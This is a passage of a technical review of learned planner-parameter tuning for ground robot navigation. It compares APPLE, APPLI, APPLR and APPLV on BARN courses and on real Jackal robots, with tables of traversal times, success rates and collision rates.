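Wang and colleagues cite TAMER and COACH but not Deep TAMER, although Warnell and Stone co-wrote both the Deep TAMER and APPLE papers. Both methods train a neural network on human scores, reuse earlier feedback, and choose whatever has the highest predicted score now. APPLE doesn't need an image encoder because its state has only 721 numbers.

APPLE's action is a parameter set, whereas Deep TAMER's was a move in a game and Nexi's was a motion. DWA still drives the robot, so experimenting on a real one is less risky. But the person judges the robot's motion without seeing the parameters that produced it. In an easy place, two quite different parameter sets may produce much the same driving and earn the same score.

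APPLE did not adopt Deep TAMER's treatment of delayed feedback. Wang and colleagues match each score with the state and parameters of the same time step and describe no correction for reaction time. MacGlashan and colleagues put the usual delay at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. The physical APPLE robot took a judgement every half second, so a press could easily be matched with the next interval or the one after. This hardly matters while the robot keeps the same parameters in similar surroundings, but just after a switch, a bad judgement of the old parameters can count against the new ones.

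### The simulated test

Wang and colleagues first tested APPLE on the BARN courses with a program in place of the human. Once per second, the program scored the robot by multiplying its forward speed by the cosine of the angle between its heading and the direction of the local goal, so driving fast toward the goal scored highest. The program gave 2.5 million scores over 250 training courses, which would take a person 29 days without a break at the same rate.

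On the 50 test courses, with 20 runs on each, both versions of APPLE outperformed the default parameters and APPLI. Three levels of feedback were significantly better than two. Finer levels added little, except that continuous scores further improved the continuous version. With those scores, it was significantly faster on 29 per cent of the courses than APPLR, which learns by trial and error in simulation.

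The stand-in rewarded speed even when the robot was about to enter a narrow exit, whereas TAMER relies on a trainer who looks ahead. APPLE's success despite this is encouraging, and Wang and colleagues expect human scores to be more accurate. But the stand-in also had none of a human trainer's reaction delays, distractions or changing standards. It was effectively a hand-written reward function, so the results support the learning method but don't show how well people can use it.

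Wang and colleagues attribute APPLE's advantage over APPLI to choosing parameters by expected performance instead of resemblance. But some of that advantage may come from practice, because APPLE had trained on 250 courses from the same generator as the test courses.

### The physical test

On a real Jackal, the team first used APPLI to learn four parameter sets from interventions, then added the default to make a library of five. One of the researchers then followed the robot through ten trials over about 30 minutes and pressed a joystick button whenever it drove badly. The software recorded a binary score twice a second. During training the robot explored at random 30 per cent of the time.

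The team then ran each method five times on the training course and five times on a new one. The table gives average times in seconds, with standard deviations.

| Course | Default | APPLI | APPLE (discrete) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 143.1 ± 20.0 | 79.8 ± 8.1 | 75.2 ± 4.1 |
| Unseen | 150.5 ± 24.0 | 86.4 ± 1.1 | 83.9 ± 4.6 |

APPLE nearly halved the default time on both courses. Its lead over APPLI was much smaller and, according to a later article by Xiao and colleagues, not statistically significant. The original paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, that APPLE can even improve on parameters learned from richer kinds of interaction. The physical results support the weaker claim that judgements did about as well as interventions at choosing from the same library.

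APPLE did beat APPLI significantly on a later course, as part of a combined learning cycle, averaging 76.4 seconds against 88.8. But APPLE had received feedback on that course, while APPLI's interventions came from an earlier one. The comparison shows the value of extra training on the course being tested, but not that a robot learns more from judgements than it would from interventions.

### Silence as approval

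In the physical test, the researcher gave only negative feedback, and the software recorded "good" whenever the researcher pressed nothing. Wang and colleagues did this to reduce the trainer's work. They acknowledge that it isn't standard and can be undesirable, but they kept it because it gave good results.

APPLE treats silence as approval, whereas silence has no effect on learning in TAMER and leaves the policy unchanged in COACH. A trainer who looks away for one minute therefore adds 120 approvals, whatever the robot does. Treating silence as approval also makes the delay problem worse, because a late press labels the wrong half second "bad" and leaves the half second the person objected to labelled "good".

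APPLE worked when the feedback came from an attentive researcher who knew the rule. A casual user might press the button only for serious failures, and APPLE would then learn that slow but uneventful driving is good. APPLI had a similar weakness on BARN when it learned only from obvious failures.

### Is the feedback sparse, and are the users non-experts?

Wang and colleagues call evaluative feedback "accessible but sparse". Sparse here means that each judgement carries little information, since "bad" doesn't tell the robot what to do instead. But the robot received many judgements. Thirty minutes at two scores per second gives up to 3,600 labels, though most may have been automatic approvals, and the trainer had to watch throughout. In their conclusion, they call this feedback "relatively dense" and say that users may not always pay such close attention. How little feedback would be enough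 is one of the questions they leave for future work.

APPLE's need for a good starting library is a more serious limit. Wang and colleagues report that it typically cannot learn without one. In the physical test the library came from interventions, so someone had already driven the robot before anyone could train it with a button. Wang and colleagues suggest that a user could instead create a library by coarse tuning, for example by raising the speed limit to make an aggressive driving mode. The user would not have to drive the robot first, but would have to know which settings to change. APPLE is better understood as a way to choose among decent parameter sets than as a replacement for the methods that produce them.

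APPLE could plausibly learn from non-expert users, but this is untested. Its only human trainer was a researcher trying to reduce traversal time, and the paper leaves a study of users with different levels of expertise to future work. The best evidence comes from earlier experiments, in which TAMER and Deep TAMER worked with groups of trainers, including some who couldn't program. Those trainers watched games and simulations on a screen. Judging a robot's driving while walking behind it may be easier or harder, and people may disagree more about what good driving is.

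### Newer work on feedback for robots

Small studies are common in this field. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) covers 20 studies in which real people gave feedback to physical or simulated robots. Ten were pilots with fewer than 25 participants. Only one study measured whether people felt safe, and only one measured trust.

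Coroiu and colleagues also ran a virtual-reality experiment on how close a robot should come to a person. Participants' feedback reflected their sense of safety better when they chose when to give it than when the system prompted them. That favours a button like APPLE's over a prompt every half second, but it doesn't justify counting the time between presses as approval.

Tests with novices on real robots are practical. *BlenDAgger* (2026), a study of people correcting a robot arm, recruited 15 participants and excluded the one with extensive robotics experience. The remaining 14 rated their experience of controlling a robot arm at 0.5 out of 5 on average, and each session took two hours. Because they gave corrections rather than scores, APPLE still needs its own test with novices, for which this study is a model.

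Other researchers have tried to make the scores more reliable. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) addresses the shifting standards that MacGlashan and colleagues observed. It converts real-time scores into comparisons between moments within a short window, so the trainer's standards have little time to change. A similar step might help APPLE, which pools early and late judgements. *Training People to Reward Robots* (2025) instead teaches trainers to give better rewards, using a visual interface where they practise and see how their choices compare with the ideal.

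*HALO* (2025) collects feedback offline. People answer five yes-or-no questions about a robot's camera view and a proposed motion, such as whether the robot is in immediate danger, and their answers train a reward model for navigation. This avoids the reaction-time problem, but the person no longer teaches the robot as it drives.

A richer signal may also reduce the amount of feedback needed. In *CueLearner*, by Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025), the trainer says how to improve an action, for example "more to the left". In a simulated navigation task, a four-legged robot learned from 350 to 500 such hints, almost ten times fewer labels than it needed with good-or-bad scores. Programs generated the feedback for that comparison, so the saving with people could be smaller. The researchers also trained a navigation policy with human feedback and ran it on a physical robot. Their hints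 adjusted the direction of movement, but similar hints could adjust planner parameters. For example, "slower" would lower the speed limit, and "more room" would raise the obstacle weight or the inflation radius.

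## Learning parameters in simulation, and combining it with human input

APPLE still needs someone to watch the robot and press a button. APPLR needs no human input beyond a hand-written reward function, because the robot learns by trial and error in simulation. In *APPLR*, Xu, Dhamankar and colleagues (2020) avoided learning from people because parameters learned from a demonstration mostly suit the place where the person drove, and because a robot that imitates a cautious driver also drives cautiously.

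### The reward and the training

At every step the robot receives a weighted sum of three terms:

R = c_f × R_f + c_p × R_p + c_c × R_c

R_f is −1 at each step until the robot reaches the goal, so delay is costly. On its own it would give little guidance, since every step before the goal scores the same. R_p therefore rewards progress. It is the distance the robot has just moved, measured in the direction of the goal:

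R_p = (pₜ₊₁ − pₜ) · (β − pₜ) / |β − pₜ|

Here p is the robot's position and β is the goal. R_c is −1/d, where d is the shortest distance in the laser scan. Before weighting, the penalty is 2 at half a metre from an obstacle and 10 at ten centimetres.

The policy takes 720 laser distances, the direction of the local goal and the previous parameters as input, and sets eight DWA parameters every two seconds. The researchers capped the laser distances at two metres, so they don't show obstacles farther away. At top speed, the Jackal would travel four metres before the parameters were updated, though DWA keeps checking for collisions between updates.

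The training algorithm, TD3, suits actions that can take any value in a range, as most planner parameters can. Besides the policy, it trains two networks called critics. Each estimates Q(s, θ), the total future reward if the robot uses θ now and follows the policy afterwards. A critic learns by comparing its estimate with

r + γQ(s′, θ′)

which is the reward received plus the estimated value of the next situation. The policy then shifts towards parameters with a higher Q. This also draws it towards parameters that a critic has overrated by mistake, so TD3 relies on the lower of the two estimates.

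Xu and colleagues trained on 250 BARN courses and kept 50 for testing. They ran simulated robots on 500 processors and pooled the experience for a single learner. Training took about six hours and five million steps, or roughly 116 days of driving at two seconds per step. They added random noise to the parameters to make the robots try alternatives, and gradually reduced it.

### Why looking ahead can help

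Suppose a robot is five metres from its goal, with a narrow gap in between. With fast settings, it gains three metres in the first step but reaches the gap badly aligned, spends three steps turning and reversing, and then covers the last two metres in one step. With slow settings, it gains one metre, then two, then two. Each step subtracts 1 from the reward and each metre gained adds 1. The fast settings get a higher reward in the first step, 2 against 0, but with γ = 0.95 their discounted total is about 0.10, compared with 1.85 for the slow settings.

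APPLD chooses parameters by the kind of place the robot is in and does no such calculation. It can learn some foresight from a teacher who slows down before a gap, but only if the approach to the gap is a separate context.

It is less clear how much foresight contributes to APPLR's results. Even with a stand-in trainer that rewarded only immediate speed towards the goal, APPLE was significantly faster than APPLR on 29 per cent of the test courses. The two methods differed in other ways, but a learner evidently doesn't need long-range planning to do well on BARN.

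### Two sets of simulation results

The 2020 preprint and the 2022 article by Xiao and colleagues report quite different gains over DWA with default parameters.

| | 2020 preprint | 2022 article |
|---|---|---|
| Runs per course | 20 | 40 |
| Training courses, default to APPLR | 13.2 to 12.0 s (9.6% faster) | 27.1 to 20.8 s (23.2% faster) |
| Test courses, default to APPLR | 13.0 to 12.3 s (6% faster) | 26.3 to 22.4 s (14.8% faster) |
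| Test courses where APPLR was significantly faster | 30% | 40% |
| Test courses where APPLR was significantly slower | 6% | 8% |

For the article, the researchers stopped each run at 50 seconds, counted a failure as 70 seconds and averaged the results of three training runs. The default planner's average doubled although its parameters had not changed, so the scoring probably explains much of the difference. If a successful default run still took about 13 seconds, a failure rate of about one in four would produce the new average. The same calculation for APPLR gives a failure rate of 15 to 18 per cent. If these estimates are right, most of the larger gain comes from avoiding failures, and only about a second comes from faster driving.

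The 14.8 per cent gain on test courses has a p-value of 0.053, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, but with only three training runs, a real gain of this size could easily miss it. APPLR also did better in the course-by-course results, so the gain is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

In the preprint, APPLR was significantly faster on 57 per cent of courses in the easiest third, but on only 24 per cent in the middle third and 28 per cent in the hardest. Xu and colleagues suspected that DWA was already near its limit on hard courses and that better results there would need a different planner.

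### The physical course

The researchers then tested the simulation-trained policy on a real Jackal, on a course of cardboard boxes unlike any in BARN. One of them also drove the course as a demonstration for APPLD, which learned three contexts from it. Over five runs each, APPLR averaged 34.4 seconds and APPLD 43.2. The default planner failed one of its five runs and averaged 72.8 seconds over the other four.

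APPLR's lead over APPLD is statistically significant (p = 0.014), even though APPLD had the advantage of a demonstration on the test course. Xu and colleagues offer two explanations: the demonstrator drove conservatively in places, and APPLR could change its parameters continually while APPLD had three fixed sets. The experiment doesn't test these explanations separately. APPLR also drove less smoothly in tight spaces, probably because it was rewarded for speed and clearance but not for smoothness.

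### The cycle of learning

A robot can practice extensively in simulation, but not in the actual building where it will work. Xiao and colleagues therefore combined all four methods in a "cycle of learning". Waytowich, a co-author of Deep TAMER, had proposed this scheme with others in 2018. The robot starts with APPLR. Wherever it drives badly, a person helps with a demonstration, an intervention or feedback. The robot later returns to simulation to learn from the policies that result from this help.

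The team took a Jackal through one cycle in four physical environments. The table gives average times in seconds over five runs.

| Environment | Default | APPLR | APPLD | APPLI | APPLE | Retrained APPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Open space | 9.8 | 4.4 | – | – | – | – |
| 2. Narrow gap | 30.2 | 18.6 | 12.5 | – | – | – |
| 3. Narrow corridor | 56.9 | 57.5 | 38.1 | 37.0 | – | – |
| 4. Obstacle field | 109.2 | 103.4 | 90.6 | 88.8 | 76.4 | 81.6 |

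In the open space, APPLR raised the speed limit from 0.5 to 2.0 m/s and needed no human help. In the second environment, it drove jerkily through the gap, so a person gave a full demonstration, from which APPLD learned two contexts. In the third, APPLD got stuck several times in the corridor, and a person's intervention added another context. In the fourth, the robot drove poorly among the obstacles, and APPLE used a person's feedback to improve the choice of context.

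The demonstration and the feedback each produced a significant improvement in the environments where people gave them. The intervention saved only 1.1 seconds, which could easily be chance (p = 0.45). Xiao and colleagues suggest that the corridor was so difficult that even the newly learned parameters worked poorly. Most of the improvement in that environment came from the demonstration in the previous one, which made the robot 19 seconds faster than APPLR. APPLR was slightly slower there than the default planner, so simulation training had not helped.

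In the final step, the researchers found the BARN courses on which each human-taught policy beat APPLR. They retrained APPLR on those courses, at first letting the human-taught policy choose the parameters and then gradually letting APPLR choose them. The average time on BARN fell only from 24.7 to 24.0 seconds, or less than 3 per cent. In the fourth physical environment, the retrained policy took 81.6 seconds, compared with 103.4 for the original APPLR. It was 5 seconds slower than APPLE, which had received feedback there.

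A single policy kept much of what people had taught the robot, but general performance barely changed. The experiment had no control in which APPLR trained for longer without human-taught policies, so some of the gain may come from extra training alone. Because the team used each kind of input once, in a fixed order, the times can't show which kind the robot learned most from.

### End-to-end learning catches up

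In 2021, Xu and colleagues found parameter policies much more reliable on new courses than an end-to-end policy. In the physical tests, each policy had three runs per course, and the average times include only successful runs.

| Policy | Easy (s) | Medium (s) | Hard (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default DWA | 26.5 | 29.8 | 53.7 |
| Parameter policy, laser input | 12.4 | 24.2 | 23.4 |
| Parameter policy, costmap input | 11.7 | 14.7 | 19.0 |
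| End-to-end policy, laser input | 11.3 | 15.2 (1 of 3 succeeded) | none succeeded |

Default DWA also completed all nine runs, so on these courses learning the parameters made the robot faster but no more reliable. The costmap policy was faster than the laser policy on every course, possibly because a costmap combines many scans, which smooths out sensor noise. An end-to-end policy with costmap input never learned to avoid collisions. Xu and colleagues suspect this was due to delays in processing the map, which matter more to a policy that issues commands five times a second than to one that sets parameters once a second.

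Later results are kinder to end-to-end learning. The yearly BARN competition scores each simulated run as

score = success × OT / AT

where success is 1 or 0, AT is the actual time, and OT is the time the shortest path would take at 2 m/s. The organisers treat any AT below 2 × OT as 2 × OT and any AT above 8 × OT as 8 × OT, so a successful run scores between 0.125 and 0.5. On the leaderboard of the BARN Challenge (2026), APPLR with DWA has an average of 0.305, well above default DWA's 0.166. But an end-to-end baseline trained by reinforcement learning has 0.408, which is possible only if at least 82 per cent of its runs succeeded.

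An end-to-end system, LiCS-KI, also won the physical final in 2024. According to that year's *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces*, LiCS-KI learned by imitating the conventional program that had won the year before, and a hand-written safety check could override it. It completed all ten runs on the first two courses and none of five on the hardest. The 2021 result therefore holds for the policies in that study but not for end-to-end learning in general.

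### Training the controller as well

A robot never follows a planned path exactly, and adjusting the planner can't fix the resulting errors. If the robot drifts into a wall, the learning algorithm may wrongly attribute the collision to the planner's parameters. *Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Planner Parameter Tuning* (Lu, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a study from Zhejiang University, addressed this with three layers. A learned policy sets the parameters once a second, the TEB planner produces a path ten times a second, and a learned controller corrects the speed commands fifty times a second. The researchers trained the policy and the controller in turn, freezing one while the other learned.

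| System | Success on BARN | Average time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| TEB with default parameters | 70% | 26.7 |
| With learned parameters | 84% | 13.2 |
| With learned parameters and controller | 90% | 12.9 |
| After a second round of parameter learning | 98% | 10.2 |

Learning the parameters halved the time and raised the success rate, but half of the total gain in success came later. The controller added six percentage points, and the second round of parameter learning added eight, presumably because the policy could learn more from a robot that followed its planned path.

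The pattern was similar on a real Jackal in eight indoor environments. Default TEB collided in all eight and TEB with learned parameters collided in five, while the full system completed all eight. No person drove or judged the robot during training. However, the full system adds a neural network's correction to the planner's command, so the planner's collision checks no longer cover the final motion.

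### Predicting parameters with a vision-language model

APPLV, published in March 2026 by Lu and colleagues in Xiao's group, without Warnell or Stone, keeps the planner but replaces the policy that sets its parameters with a vision-language model. The model is a neural network with three billion weights, pre-trained on images and text. Its input is a top-down drawing of the laser scan, the planned route and the robot, along with earlier frames and the current speed. Each prediction takes 0.27 to 0.47 seconds on a separate graphics processor, and the planner keeps driving with the old parameters until the prediction is ready.

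The training data was generated automatically, by APPLR policies and by an expert's hand-written rules, which pick parameters by features such as corridor width. The researchers ran both on 300 BARN courses and kept about 30,000 samples per planner, favouring runs that scored well. They trained the model to imitate these samples, then trained it further in simulation with the reinforcement learning algorithm TD3. APPLV therefore relies on an expert's knowledge and on the human-made images and text used to train the original model, but not on driving, corrections or judgements from ordinary users.

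The table gives success rates on 300 new simulated courses, followed by successful runs out of six on two physical courses. The APPLV results are for the version with TD3 practice.

| Planner | APPLR | Expert's rules | APPLV |
|---|---|---|---|
| DWA | 73%; 0 of 6 | 82%; 0 of 6 | 87%; 1 of 6 |
| TEB | 79%; 0 of 6 | 87%; 1 of 6 | 90%; 2 of 6 |
| MPPI | 79%; 1 of 6 | 84%; 3 of 6 | 90%; 6 of 6 |
| DDP | 85%; 0 of 6 | 90%; 2 of 6 | 94%; 6 of 6 |

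APPLV had the highest success rate with every planner. The expert's rules beat APPLR with every planner, which is a poor result for a method meant to save people from tuning. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024 that chose parameters without navigation training, also beat APPLR with every planner, succeeding in 81 per cent of the simulated runs with DWA and 92.5 per cent with DDP.

The results also support the earlier suspicion that DWA limits what tuning can achieve. On the physical courses, APPLV completed all twelve runs with MPPI and DDP, but only three of twelve with DWA and TEB. Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to the costmap. Small errors in the robot's position estimate distort the map, and the global planner may then find no route. Their versions of MPPI and DDP work mainly from the laser scan instead. With only six runs per combination, the exact rates are uncertain,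 but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

### How often tuned planners collide

These newer experiments also measure collisions and timeouts separately, whereas the original APPL papers mostly included them in traversal time. With APPLR choosing its parameters, DWA collided in 11.9 per cent of simulated runs and ran out of time in another 15 per cent. A planner can still collide even if it discards every path on which it expects a collision, and changing its parameters can make collisions more likely.

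TEB is the clearest case. After imitation alone, APPLV with TEB succeeded in 90.0 per cent of runs and collided in 0.8 per cent. Further training with TD3 raised the success rate only to 90.3 per cent, but it raised the collision rate to 8.9 per cent. The robot became faster and almost stopped running out of time, so the training had largely replaced timeouts with collisions, which are more dangerous. The reward included a collision penalty, but it was evidently too small.

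*Adaptive Dynamics Planning for Robot Navigation* (Lu, Mao and colleagues, 2025), from Xiao's group, used reinforcement learning to adjust how finely a planner simulates the robot's motion, which APPL had left fixed. With DWA, the collision rate still rose with top speed, from 3.0 per cent at 1 m/s to 5.0 per cent at 1.5 m/s and 17.8 per cent at 2 m/s. The fixed schedule that this method replaced had a higher collision rate at each speed, including 26.1 per cent at 2 m/s.

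### The BARN Challenge in 2026

The most recent competition took place in Vienna in June 2026. IN2BOT, from the Beijing Institute of Technology, led the simulation round with 0.4975 out of 0.5. It also won the physical final, with seven successes in nine counted runs. EW-Glab, from Ewha Womans University, came second in both. APPLR with DWA would have scored between the eleventh and twelfth of the twelve systems scored in simulation.

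The 2026 edition of *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces* reports that, for the second year running, no team in the physical final used machine learning. Successful teams still commonly change a robot's behaviour to suit its surroundings, but they write the rules by hand. IN2BOT sets its speed from the distance to the obstacle ahead and the sharpness of the turn. In 2024, the runner-up switched between sets of planner parameters when an obstacle came within 1 metre and again at 0.5 metres, much as APPLD switches between contexts.

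Tuning is still a problem for these teams. Under the 2026 rules, each team made an untuned "cold" trial on every course, and only one of the twelve trials succeeded. Engineers then had 20 to 25 minutes per course to adjust their systems and make five timed runs. In response, the organisers, led by Xiao, again called for systems that need no tuning or can tune themselves, citing the APPL papers as examples. Even after adjustment, IN2BOT's successful runs took on average about five times as long as a person driving the same course by remote control.
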